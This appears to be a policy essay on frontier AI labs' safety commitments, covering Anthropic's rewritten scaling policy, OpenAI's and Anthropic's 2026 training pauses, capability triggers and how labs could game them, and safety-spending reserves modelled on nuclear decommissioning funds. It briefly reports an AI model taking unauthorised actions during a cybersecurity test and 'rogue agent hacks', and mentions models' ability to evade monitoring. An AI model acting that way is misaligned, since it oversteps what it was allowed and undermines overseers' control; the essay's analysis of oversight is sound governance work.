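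Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was competition. It argued that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan giving Time magazine a similar reason, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

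Karnofsky adds that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a damaging pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but euro governments faced much the same temptation when a deficit limit gave them a reason to forecast higher growth.

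In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as ambitious but achievable rather than as hard commitments. The strongest security measures are now recommendations for the whole industry.

The softer goals can work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 it would find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met the goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. However, Anthropic chose the goal, graded itself, and was moderately confident of success from the start. It has also kept revising the policy, and lists four more versions between February and July 2026.

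### Can a company commit to something it can rewrite?

Critics replied that a company has not committed to a pause if it can cancel the promise before having to keep it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The new version can take effect the day the company publishes it, so anyone who relied on the old promise may get no warning.

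Some critics also said Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

The main defence is that the plan included escape clauses and regulation from the start, and that nobody expected one company to hold back for years while its rivals carried on. When METR introduced the idea of such commitments in 2023, it suggested that a developer could keep going if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for government action. Karnofsky's 2024 essay proposed a similar clause. The plan was for companies to test the safeguards voluntarily and for governments then to require them of everyone.

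That describes the design fairly but doesn't fully answer the critics. A developer that used METR's clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never invoked its own clause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". By rewriting the policy before it arose, Anthropic gave up the promise without having to declare an emergency.

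Karnofsky argues that declaring one would have backfired. Because the evidence was still ambiguous, few people would have been alarmed, and other companies would have learned that they could drop their promises without consequences. Changing the policy at the last moment would also have looked worse than changing it on principle. These arguments are reasonable, but they also cast doubt on whether an escape clause would ever work as METR intended. If using the clause openly achieves nothing, a company will prefer to rewrite the policy.

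Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to accept most of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and would rather a company admit what it won't do. However, they think a pause would have been a credible warning, which a published risk report is not, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would be a spending floor, which, unlike a pause, doesn't become far more expensive when rivals don't pause.

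### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

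Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of a requirement it had already set in its framework. OpenAI acted slightly before the requirement strictly applied, since it had not established that Astra was over the threshold.

It is less clear what caused the wider, two-week training pause that OpenAI announced on August 18. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites as background both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other models.

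OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably explains the restrictions on Astra, but the wider pause was at least partly a new decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But the pause covered OpenAI's latest models more generally, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before the Astra finding, it had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

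In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Astra is at least a partial counterexample, because the framework delayed some of OpenAI's most valuable work, though it did not stop the company. Eleven days after the announcement, many Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the secure systems first.

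### Anthropic's two slowdowns

The day after OpenAI announced its training pause, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that pause to two incidents the company had reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

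Incidents caused this pause, rather than a capability test. Version 3.0 requires a delay in two situations, and neither obviously applied, because Anthropic had close rivals and little proof that all of them had strong safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

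Amodei had by then signed a letter from employees of several AI companies asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. On November 30 Anthropic took several steps in that direction:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
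- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.
- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The first two details come from Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

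This was a new decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as early moves towards rules that should become law. Amodei still rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is also an if-then promise, but its condition is what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had been met.

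The delay to pretraining would probably postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of two to three days, or about an hour and a half for each day of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. One reason the effect is small is that research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the later training run with better methods.

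The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, the model predicts that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

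A waiting period is also a simpler if-then commitment. It applies when a company has a significantly more capable model, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, and the company doesn't have to invent a safeguard before it can begin. It may therefore be easier to keep than the promise Anthropic dropped, although someone still has to judge which models are significantly more capable. Anthropic is treating the 14-day waiting period as an experiment for now and could drop it too.

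### What makes these commitments fail

Whether a commitment holds seems to depend most on how long the safeguard takes to build. Anthropic could make its models more resistant to jailbreaks with a large but manageable effort, and OpenAI could move Astra to safer systems one workload at a time. Protecting against the most capable governments is harder. Karnofsky cites a study by the research organisation RAND which concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. He now thinks a good goal should be ambitious but achievable. However, the safeguards a lab can achieve may not be enough for the models it is building. The link between build time and kept commitments is suggestive at best, because it rests on a handful of cases at two companies.

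Unclear tests cause a different problem. Both companies cautiously acted when they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. But a lab with such weak evidence will struggle to persuade anyone else to slow down, and its managers can easily argue that the model falls just short of the trigger. Hurried testing makes this worse, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical article from 2025, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. An incident like the one at Hugging Face is harder to dispute, which may be why incidents led to some of the pauses of 2026, but a lab that waits for an incident acts only after something has gone wrong.

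The reason Anthropic stressed most was competition from rivals, which also worries people at other AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter Amodei signed, now has 1,386 signatures from people at leading AI companies and describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would use a pause to catch up. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work within months, without any agreement binding the others. Competition evidently allows a pause of several weeks, but it would be much harder on a company that stopped for several years.

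The commercial cost of a pause is hard to separate from competition, because a lab loses money mainly when customers can go elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. Investors didn't seem to mind the November delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh.

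A forecast about capability mattered more than money in Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic's leaders thought the next trigger might well be reached within two years, and Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, doubted that the safeguards could be ready by then. A shortage of money can't explain the decision, because Anthropic rewrote the policy during a period when its annualized revenue grew almost fivefold, between the end of 2025 and May 2026.

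## What if capability arrives earlier or later than forecast?

Most recent forecasts of AI capability have turned out too low. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

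METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR previously estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. Later data showed it growing about tenfold a year, and *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about those data, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

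That month the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had just found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

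The next forecast won't necessarily be too low as well, because forecasters who have just been surprised may overcorrect.

### When capability comes early

Suppose a lab starts building a safeguard that takes 24 months to finish, expecting to need it in 30. If the capability that requires the safeguard arrives after 15 months, the safeguard will still be nine months from completion.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In early 2026, its leaders thought a model might well reach the next thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy within two years. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that by November Anthropic had apparently crossed one of them, a dramatic speed-up of AI development. If Cotra is right, the threshold arrived well before the two years were up, and Karnofsky had doubted that the safeguards could be ready even in two years.

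A spending promise has a similar problem, because a safety team needs time to prepare before it can use several times as much compute.

### When capability comes late

If the same lab has its safeguard ready in 24 months but the capability takes 50, it has paid for more than two years of protection it didn't need. Any chips it reserved look idle, and other managers can point out at every budget meeting that the danger hasn't appeared. The lab may abandon its promise before the capability arrives, even though the forecast was wrong only about the date.

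Money spent early isn't necessarily wasted, because the research is still useful later. In Gan's model, a lab usually loses little by committing to a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works, except when safety work also makes models more capable. Early spending helps in the model even if AI is less dangerous than feared. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the dangerous case and from 25 to 14 percent in the milder one. These cases differ in how dangerous AI is, not in when it arrives, but a lab deciding whether to spend early is uncertain about both. Spending on safeguards for one particular system is the most likely to be wasted, because the lab may replace that system before it needs them.

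### What could set off the promise?

A lab that wants to postpone a safety commitment has a reason to make its models look weak, but it wants them to look strong in its advertising. This conflict affects how easily the lab can manipulate each trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | How a lab could delay it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before its later training | Change the training so that the number gets worse | Only with access to the model and test data |
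| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Overall performance on many benchmarks | Keep the strongest model private | Yes, for released models |
| Task time horizon | How long a task the model can complete half the time | Keep the model private, or limit how much work it does in the test | Yes for released models, but at high cost |
| Training compute | Number of calculations used in training | Train more efficiently, or move work outside the part that counts | Only with audited chip records |
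| Calendar date | Nothing about the model | Renegotiate the date | Yes |

### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

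*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards and gives the company's figures since GPT-3.5. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and would not cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A lab could also use perplexity to decide when to increase its safety budget. Perplexity is calculated from loss, which helps predict how strong a finished model will be, so it could give the lab some warning.

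Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, summarises them.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 versus 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

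A lab could also make the loss worse with little effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. It may even be unclear what counts as cheating if a lab changes how it divides text into tokens.

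Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The objection applies less to a spending trigger, since a lab could keep pretraining if it paid for the extra safety work. But a lab that wanted to avoid paying would still have some reason to shift towards reinforcement learning.

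Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but OpenAI's Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would help, provided a reasonable third party judged it.

OpenAI's figures also show how badly a forecast of loss can go wrong. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Someone who set a trigger 0.1 below the February level and extrapolated the old trend would have expected it to fire in four and a half years. At the new pace, it would take less than eight months.

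Before that, the trigger could have gone years without firing while models improved. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the ECI rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2. Anyone watching only the loss could have concluded that the danger was arriving later than forecast.

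Researchers disagree about why the loss then fell so quickly. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once. If so, the fast pace may not last. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement error. OpenAI measured the loss on a small private sample of its own code, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

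### Benchmarks and time horizons

The ECI doesn't have the same limitation, because Epoch AI tests finished models. It scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

A low ECI score is bad for sales, so a lab has little reason to make a released model look weak. The index also seems reasonably reproducible, since Anthropic's internal scores for the four OpenAI models that Kaplan compared are all within three points of Epoch AI's. But the margin of error is wide enough that people could dispute whether a model has reached a threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

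Unreleased models are a bigger problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's article, notes that Anthropic's data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models rule out the argument that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump, though the public models alone could support it.

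An outside evaluator could test internal models, but might not be able to publish the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to keep rivals from learning anything that could speed up their work.

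Time horizons are easier to understand than an index because they are measured in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. This becomes expensive as models improve and the tasks get longer. The longest horizon METR reported for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, METR will need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

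Different triggers can also give conflicting results. On December 5, METR researchers tried to explain why the loss of OpenAI's models had broken its trend while the ECI had not. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If that is right, a lab could lower a model's score by limiting its output during the test.

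### Compute and calendar dates

Training compute was a much better trigger a few years ago. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced stronger models, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Labs now also improve models through reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's output), and a compute threshold may not fully count these methods.

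A compute threshold can miss the best models. The Biden administration used 10²⁶ training calculations as the threshold for reporting a model to the US government. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer calculations than that, in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心. These included models that advanced the frontier.

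Auditors could still check compute more directly than they can check capability. Dean and Larsen propose that labs log the chip hours, user, model and data for each job. They estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a lab tried to cheat. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to look for cheating through work on hidden chips as well as mislabelled work on the chips they can see.

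If a safety commitment takes effect on a calendar date, no one has to measure capability to trigger it, and a lab can't postpone it by hiding a model. But the date may be wrong if the forecast behind it is wrong. If a lab promises to raise its safety budget in 2031 because it expects dangerous models then, and they arrive in 2029, the increase comes two years late.

### 25 percent for safety by 205 points

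*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, calls for AI companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the ECI. That share would increase as capabilities rise further.

The 25 percent comes from nuclear power plants, where ptd found that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. ptd based the threshold on a comparison between the worst nuclear accident and the most damaging AI attack. ptd estimates that Chernobyl caused $700 billion in damage and that a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance caused roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169 on the ECI. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points, because that increase used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

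These numbers reproduce the threshold of 205. Chernobyl's damage was about 156 times $4.5 billion, the middle estimate for the hack. That is 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, and adding 36 to 169 gives 205. ptd calls the conversion "heavily simplified and inaccurate". Its weakest part is probably the assumption that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as dangerous, since nobody has measured this.

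The same conversion gives a rough date. Going from 169 to 205 takes 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at METR's new and old doubling times, and how the estimate changes if the conversion is slightly wrong.

| ECI points per doubling | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 32 months | 63 months |
| 5 | 7.2 | 26 months | 50 months |
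| 6 | 6 | 22 months | 42 months |

Twenty-six months from November 2026 is early 2029, and 50 months is early 2031. The shorter estimate fits recent scores better. The best public score rose from 154 in November 2025 to at least 169 a year later. At 15 points a year, another 36 points would take about 29 months.

A 36-point gain could come much sooner if internal models count. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025. If its internal models are now improving twice as fast, as METR's assessment suggests, the gain would take about 17 months.

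The trigger may also come too late to help much. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks at about 210 points, only one doubling after 205, which leaves about four to seven months. ptd admits that asking for 25 percent so late "seems like a bad joke" next to proposals that would cap research compute below 20 percent, but argues that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

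Labs would have to start preparing long before 205. If a lab's research compute grows 2.5-fold a year and safety's share has to rise from Anthropic's 6 percent to 25 percent within 26 months, the lab's safety researchers would have to use about 30 times as much compute as they do now. A lab that waited until its models were close to 205 would probably be unable to use the increase well, so the proposal would work better if the share rose in steps from today's level.

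### When revenue and capability part

Revenue and capability have tended to rise together over several years, because customers pay for better models, but they can diverge over a few months. OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October 2026 while its research continued to advance. On November 24 the company released a proof of exactly how fast computers can multiply very large matrices, which had been an open problem for decades (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Two days earlier, it had published perplexity figures that include an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2.

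A pledge of 3 percent of revenue would have paid for no more safety work in November than in September, although AI models' time horizons grow by almost half in two months at the pace METR estimates. If OpenAI's sales had fallen by a tenth, the safety budget would have fallen by a tenth too, while the company's researchers worked with more capable models. More capable models are not always riskier, since safeguards can improve as well, but they usually give safety researchers more to test.

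A lab's caution can widen the gap between capability and revenue. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, it gave up whatever customers would have paid for the model. If it had pledged a share of revenue to safety, it would also have owed less for safety just after deciding that the model wasn't safe enough to sell. Models that a lab uses only internally earn nothing from customers, but someone could still steal them, and they can still misbehave or speed up the development of stronger models.

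A safety budget tied to capability has a different weakness. It can require more safety spending when the lab is short of money. OpenAI had enough cash in late 2026 to pay for a larger safety budget despite disappointing sales, but a lab with less cash might have had to choose between keeping its safety promise and honoring its chip contracts.

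## Which spending rule would survive a downturn or a missed forecast?

A lab that wants to protect its safety researchers from a slump needs a different spending rule from a lab that wants their budget to keep pace with its models. Applying several rules to the same series of good and bad years shows how they differ.

A hypothetical lab earns $20 billion in its first year and $30 billion in its second. It meets its forecast in year 3 and misses it in year 4. Its revenue falls by a quarter in year 5, for which it had forecast $110 billion, and recovers in year 6. The lab ordered chips based on its forecasts and can't easily cancel the orders, so its capability research keeps growing through the slump.

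### Five rules on one path

The table shows what the lab would spend on safety under five rules. The three-year average covers the current year and the two before it. Under the floor rule, the lab spends 4 percent of its revenue, but never less than it spent the year before. Whenever revenue grows, the lab also puts 1 percent of revenue into a reserve, which covers the shortfall in years when 4 percent of revenue is less than the previous year's spending.

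| In billions of dollars | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue | 50 | 75 | 110 | 80 |
| Actual revenue | 50 | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| Cost of capability research compute | 20 | 30 | 40 | 44 |
| Safety: 4% of forecast revenue | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.40 | 3.20 |
| Safety: 4% of actual revenue | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| Safety: 4% of three-year average | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
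| Safety: floor with a reserve | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| Safety: 10% of capability research compute | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

The floor protects the level of spending. In year 5 the lab pays $1.8 billion, which is 4 percent of what it earned, and the reserve covers the remaining $0.6 billion.

A pledge of 4 percent of actual revenue protects safety's share, but the budget falls by a quarter in year 5. It then grows by 78 percent in year 6, when the lab may have to replace people it has just laid off.

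A safety budget set as a share of capability research compute tracks the risk best. Between years 3 and 5, the budget doubles along with capability research, although revenue falls by a tenth. Compute is still a rough guide to risk, because labs keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips. This rule is also hardest to afford when revenue is down. In year 5 it takes 8.9 percent of the lab's revenue, more than twice the share it took in year 3.

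The forecast-based rule costs even more that year, 9.8 percent, and only because the sales forecast was wrong. A year later the forecast is more cautious, so the safety budget falls by 27 percent while revenue rises sharply.

The three-year average rises every year, even in the slump. Such an average falls only when revenue drops below its level three years earlier, and a lab that has been growing fast can lose a lot of revenue before that happens. But the budget lags behind the lab's growth, so over the four years safety gets 18 percent less than it would from 4 percent of actual revenue.

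A lab could combine the floor with the compute share and spend whichever is higher. This is probably the best rule for a lab worried about both sales and capabilities, but it needs a much larger reserve. In year 5 the lab would have to spend $4 billion, and 4 percent of revenue would cover only $1.8 billion. The other $2.2 billion would have to come from the reserve, which holds half that much.

### How large a reserve, and how to fill it

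Deposits into the reserve should depend on revenue growth, not on beating the forecast. The invented lab never beats its forecast in these four years, so if it saved only revenue above the forecast, as Louisiana does, its reserve would be empty when the slump came.

The size of the reserve depends on how far revenue might fall and for how long. If the lab keeps paying its usual percentage of revenue and the reserve covers the rest, then:

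months of safety spending needed = 12 × fraction of revenue lost × years the loss lasts

The slump in the example requires 3 months' worth (12 × 0.25 × 1). If revenue halved for two years, the lab would need 12 months' worth. Twelve months is a cautious target but a sensible one for a company whose customers can leave at short notice.

By this measure, the lab in the example has saved too little. It enters year 5 with $1.1 billion, enough for five and a half months of safety spending. If revenue stayed at $45 billion for a second year, the reserve would run out about ten months into that second year.

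To build a 12-month reserve by the end of year 4, the lab would have had to save about 2.2 percent of its revenue in years 3 and 4, on top of the 4 percent it was already spending on safety. That is a lot to take out of revenue, but a lab could fill much of the reserve at once when it raises money from investors. Anthropic's safety compute cost very roughly $1 billion a year in mid-2026, so a 12-month reserve for it would have taken about 1.5 percent of the $65 billion the company raised from investors that May.

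### Money the operator can't reach

If the lab kept the reserve in its own bank account, every team could argue for a share of it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds nuclear plant owners to a stricter rule. They must arrange funding in advance for decommissioning, which means shutting a reactor down for good and removing the radioactive material, because most of the cost comes after the plant has stopped earning money. Decommissioning a reactor usually costs $300 million to $400 million, according to an NRC spokesperson in Ideastream Public Media's *Fed Rules Set Aside Funding for Nuke Cleanup* (2018).

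The regulation, which appears in the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, allows several methods. An owner can pay the full amount at the start, pay it in gradually if electricity customers have to cover the cost, or provide a guarantee. The main protections for money in a fund are these:

- The account must be "outside the administrative control" of the owner.
- If the owner isn't a regulated utility, the fund's manager may not buy the securities of the owner or of any other company that runs reactors.
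- While the plant is operating, the NRC must get 30 working days' notice of any withdrawal other than routine costs, and it can block the payment.
- Owners may normally assume that the fund will earn no more than 2 percent a year above inflation.

A reserve for OpenAI's safety work would break the second rule if it held OpenAI shares. The last rule is useful because it limits how far an owner can rely on an optimistic forecast instead of making deposits.

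### How well the nuclear funds have worked

American nuclear funds have often fallen short, but so far they have recovered. In 2001 the NRC relied on owners' plans for future deposits and reported that every owner was on track. *Nuclear Regulation* (2003), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, looked instead at what owners had recently paid in and found that several could end up with too little. Euro area governments similarly made their deficits look better by counting on improvements that hadn't happened yet.

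The 2008 stock market crash was a harder test. At the end of 2006, the funds held $35.8 billion, about 84 percent of the minimum owners would eventually need. Two years later they held $31.3 billion, or 67 percent of the minimum, according to the NRC's *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009). The NRC found that 27 of the 104 operating reactors were short by a total of more than $2.4 billion. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NRC to send shortfall letters to 30 atomic plants* said only four or five plants fall short in a normal year.

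The crash was only partly to blame. A typical fund held 60 percent of its money in shares, so it lost much less than the stock market did. Owners' deposits had also shrunk, from an average of $1.5 billion a year before 2003 to about $562 million in 2008. Part of the decline was harmless, because some owners had paid in advance and others had more years left to save. But owners had paid in less partly because rising share prices made the funds look healthy. Estimates of the cost of dismantling the plants had also risen by more than $4.6 billion in two years.

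Shortfalls were much more common among owners without regulated electricity prices. Sixteen of their 28 reactors were short, compared with 9 of the 67 owned by utilities. Utilities can usually pass the cost on to customers. At Peach Bottom Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, for example, the NRC accepts unavoidable charges on electricity customers as cover for any gap, but an AI lab has no customers who would have to pay such charges.

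At the end of 2024 the funds for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, and the NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) identified no shortfalls. Owners must correct any shortfall by their next report, normally within two years. That deadline probably helped keep the funds on track, but so did years of rising share prices.

The official minimum may also be too low. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2012) compared it with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors and found that it covered only 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost at five of them. The owner of Beaver Valley 1 expects to have about $415 million at shutdown, but the cost estimate for that site is $921 million, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. The NRC doesn't call this a shortfall, because it also considers how the fund will grow and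 when the owner will need the money.

Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which covers the decommissioning of eight nuclear power stations, needed £5.1 billion of public money in 2020. In March 2021 it held £14.8 billion against an estimated decommissioning cost of £23.5 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022). Investment returns over decades are meant to close much of that gap. The fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025) puts its assets at £20.7 billion, after £2.4 billion of payments so far.

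The main lesson for an AI lab is to keep its reserve out of shares altogether. A nuclear plant owner can wait decades for the stock market to recover, but a lab needs its reserve in a slump, when share prices are probably low too. The lab should also keep making deposits until the reserve is full, however well its investments are doing.

### Who releases the money, and in what form

An outside trustee could hold the reserve and release money when the lab's audited revenue over six months is lower than in the same months a year earlier. The trustee would pay out only the gap between the floor and 4 percent of actual revenue. In year 4 of the example, the trustee would release nothing, because revenue missed the forecast but still grew.

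The release of the reserve should be automatic. If the lab's managers had to ask for the money, they might not ask for fear of worrying investors, much as many states and banks left their reserves unused in 2020. A second condition could release up to half of the reserve if a model reached a dangerous capability earlier than the lab had planned.

The lab should hold its reserve for a slump in cash or short-term government bonds because, unlike prepaid compute, these can pay for salaries and outside grants. In a slump, the lab would probably have spare chips anyway.

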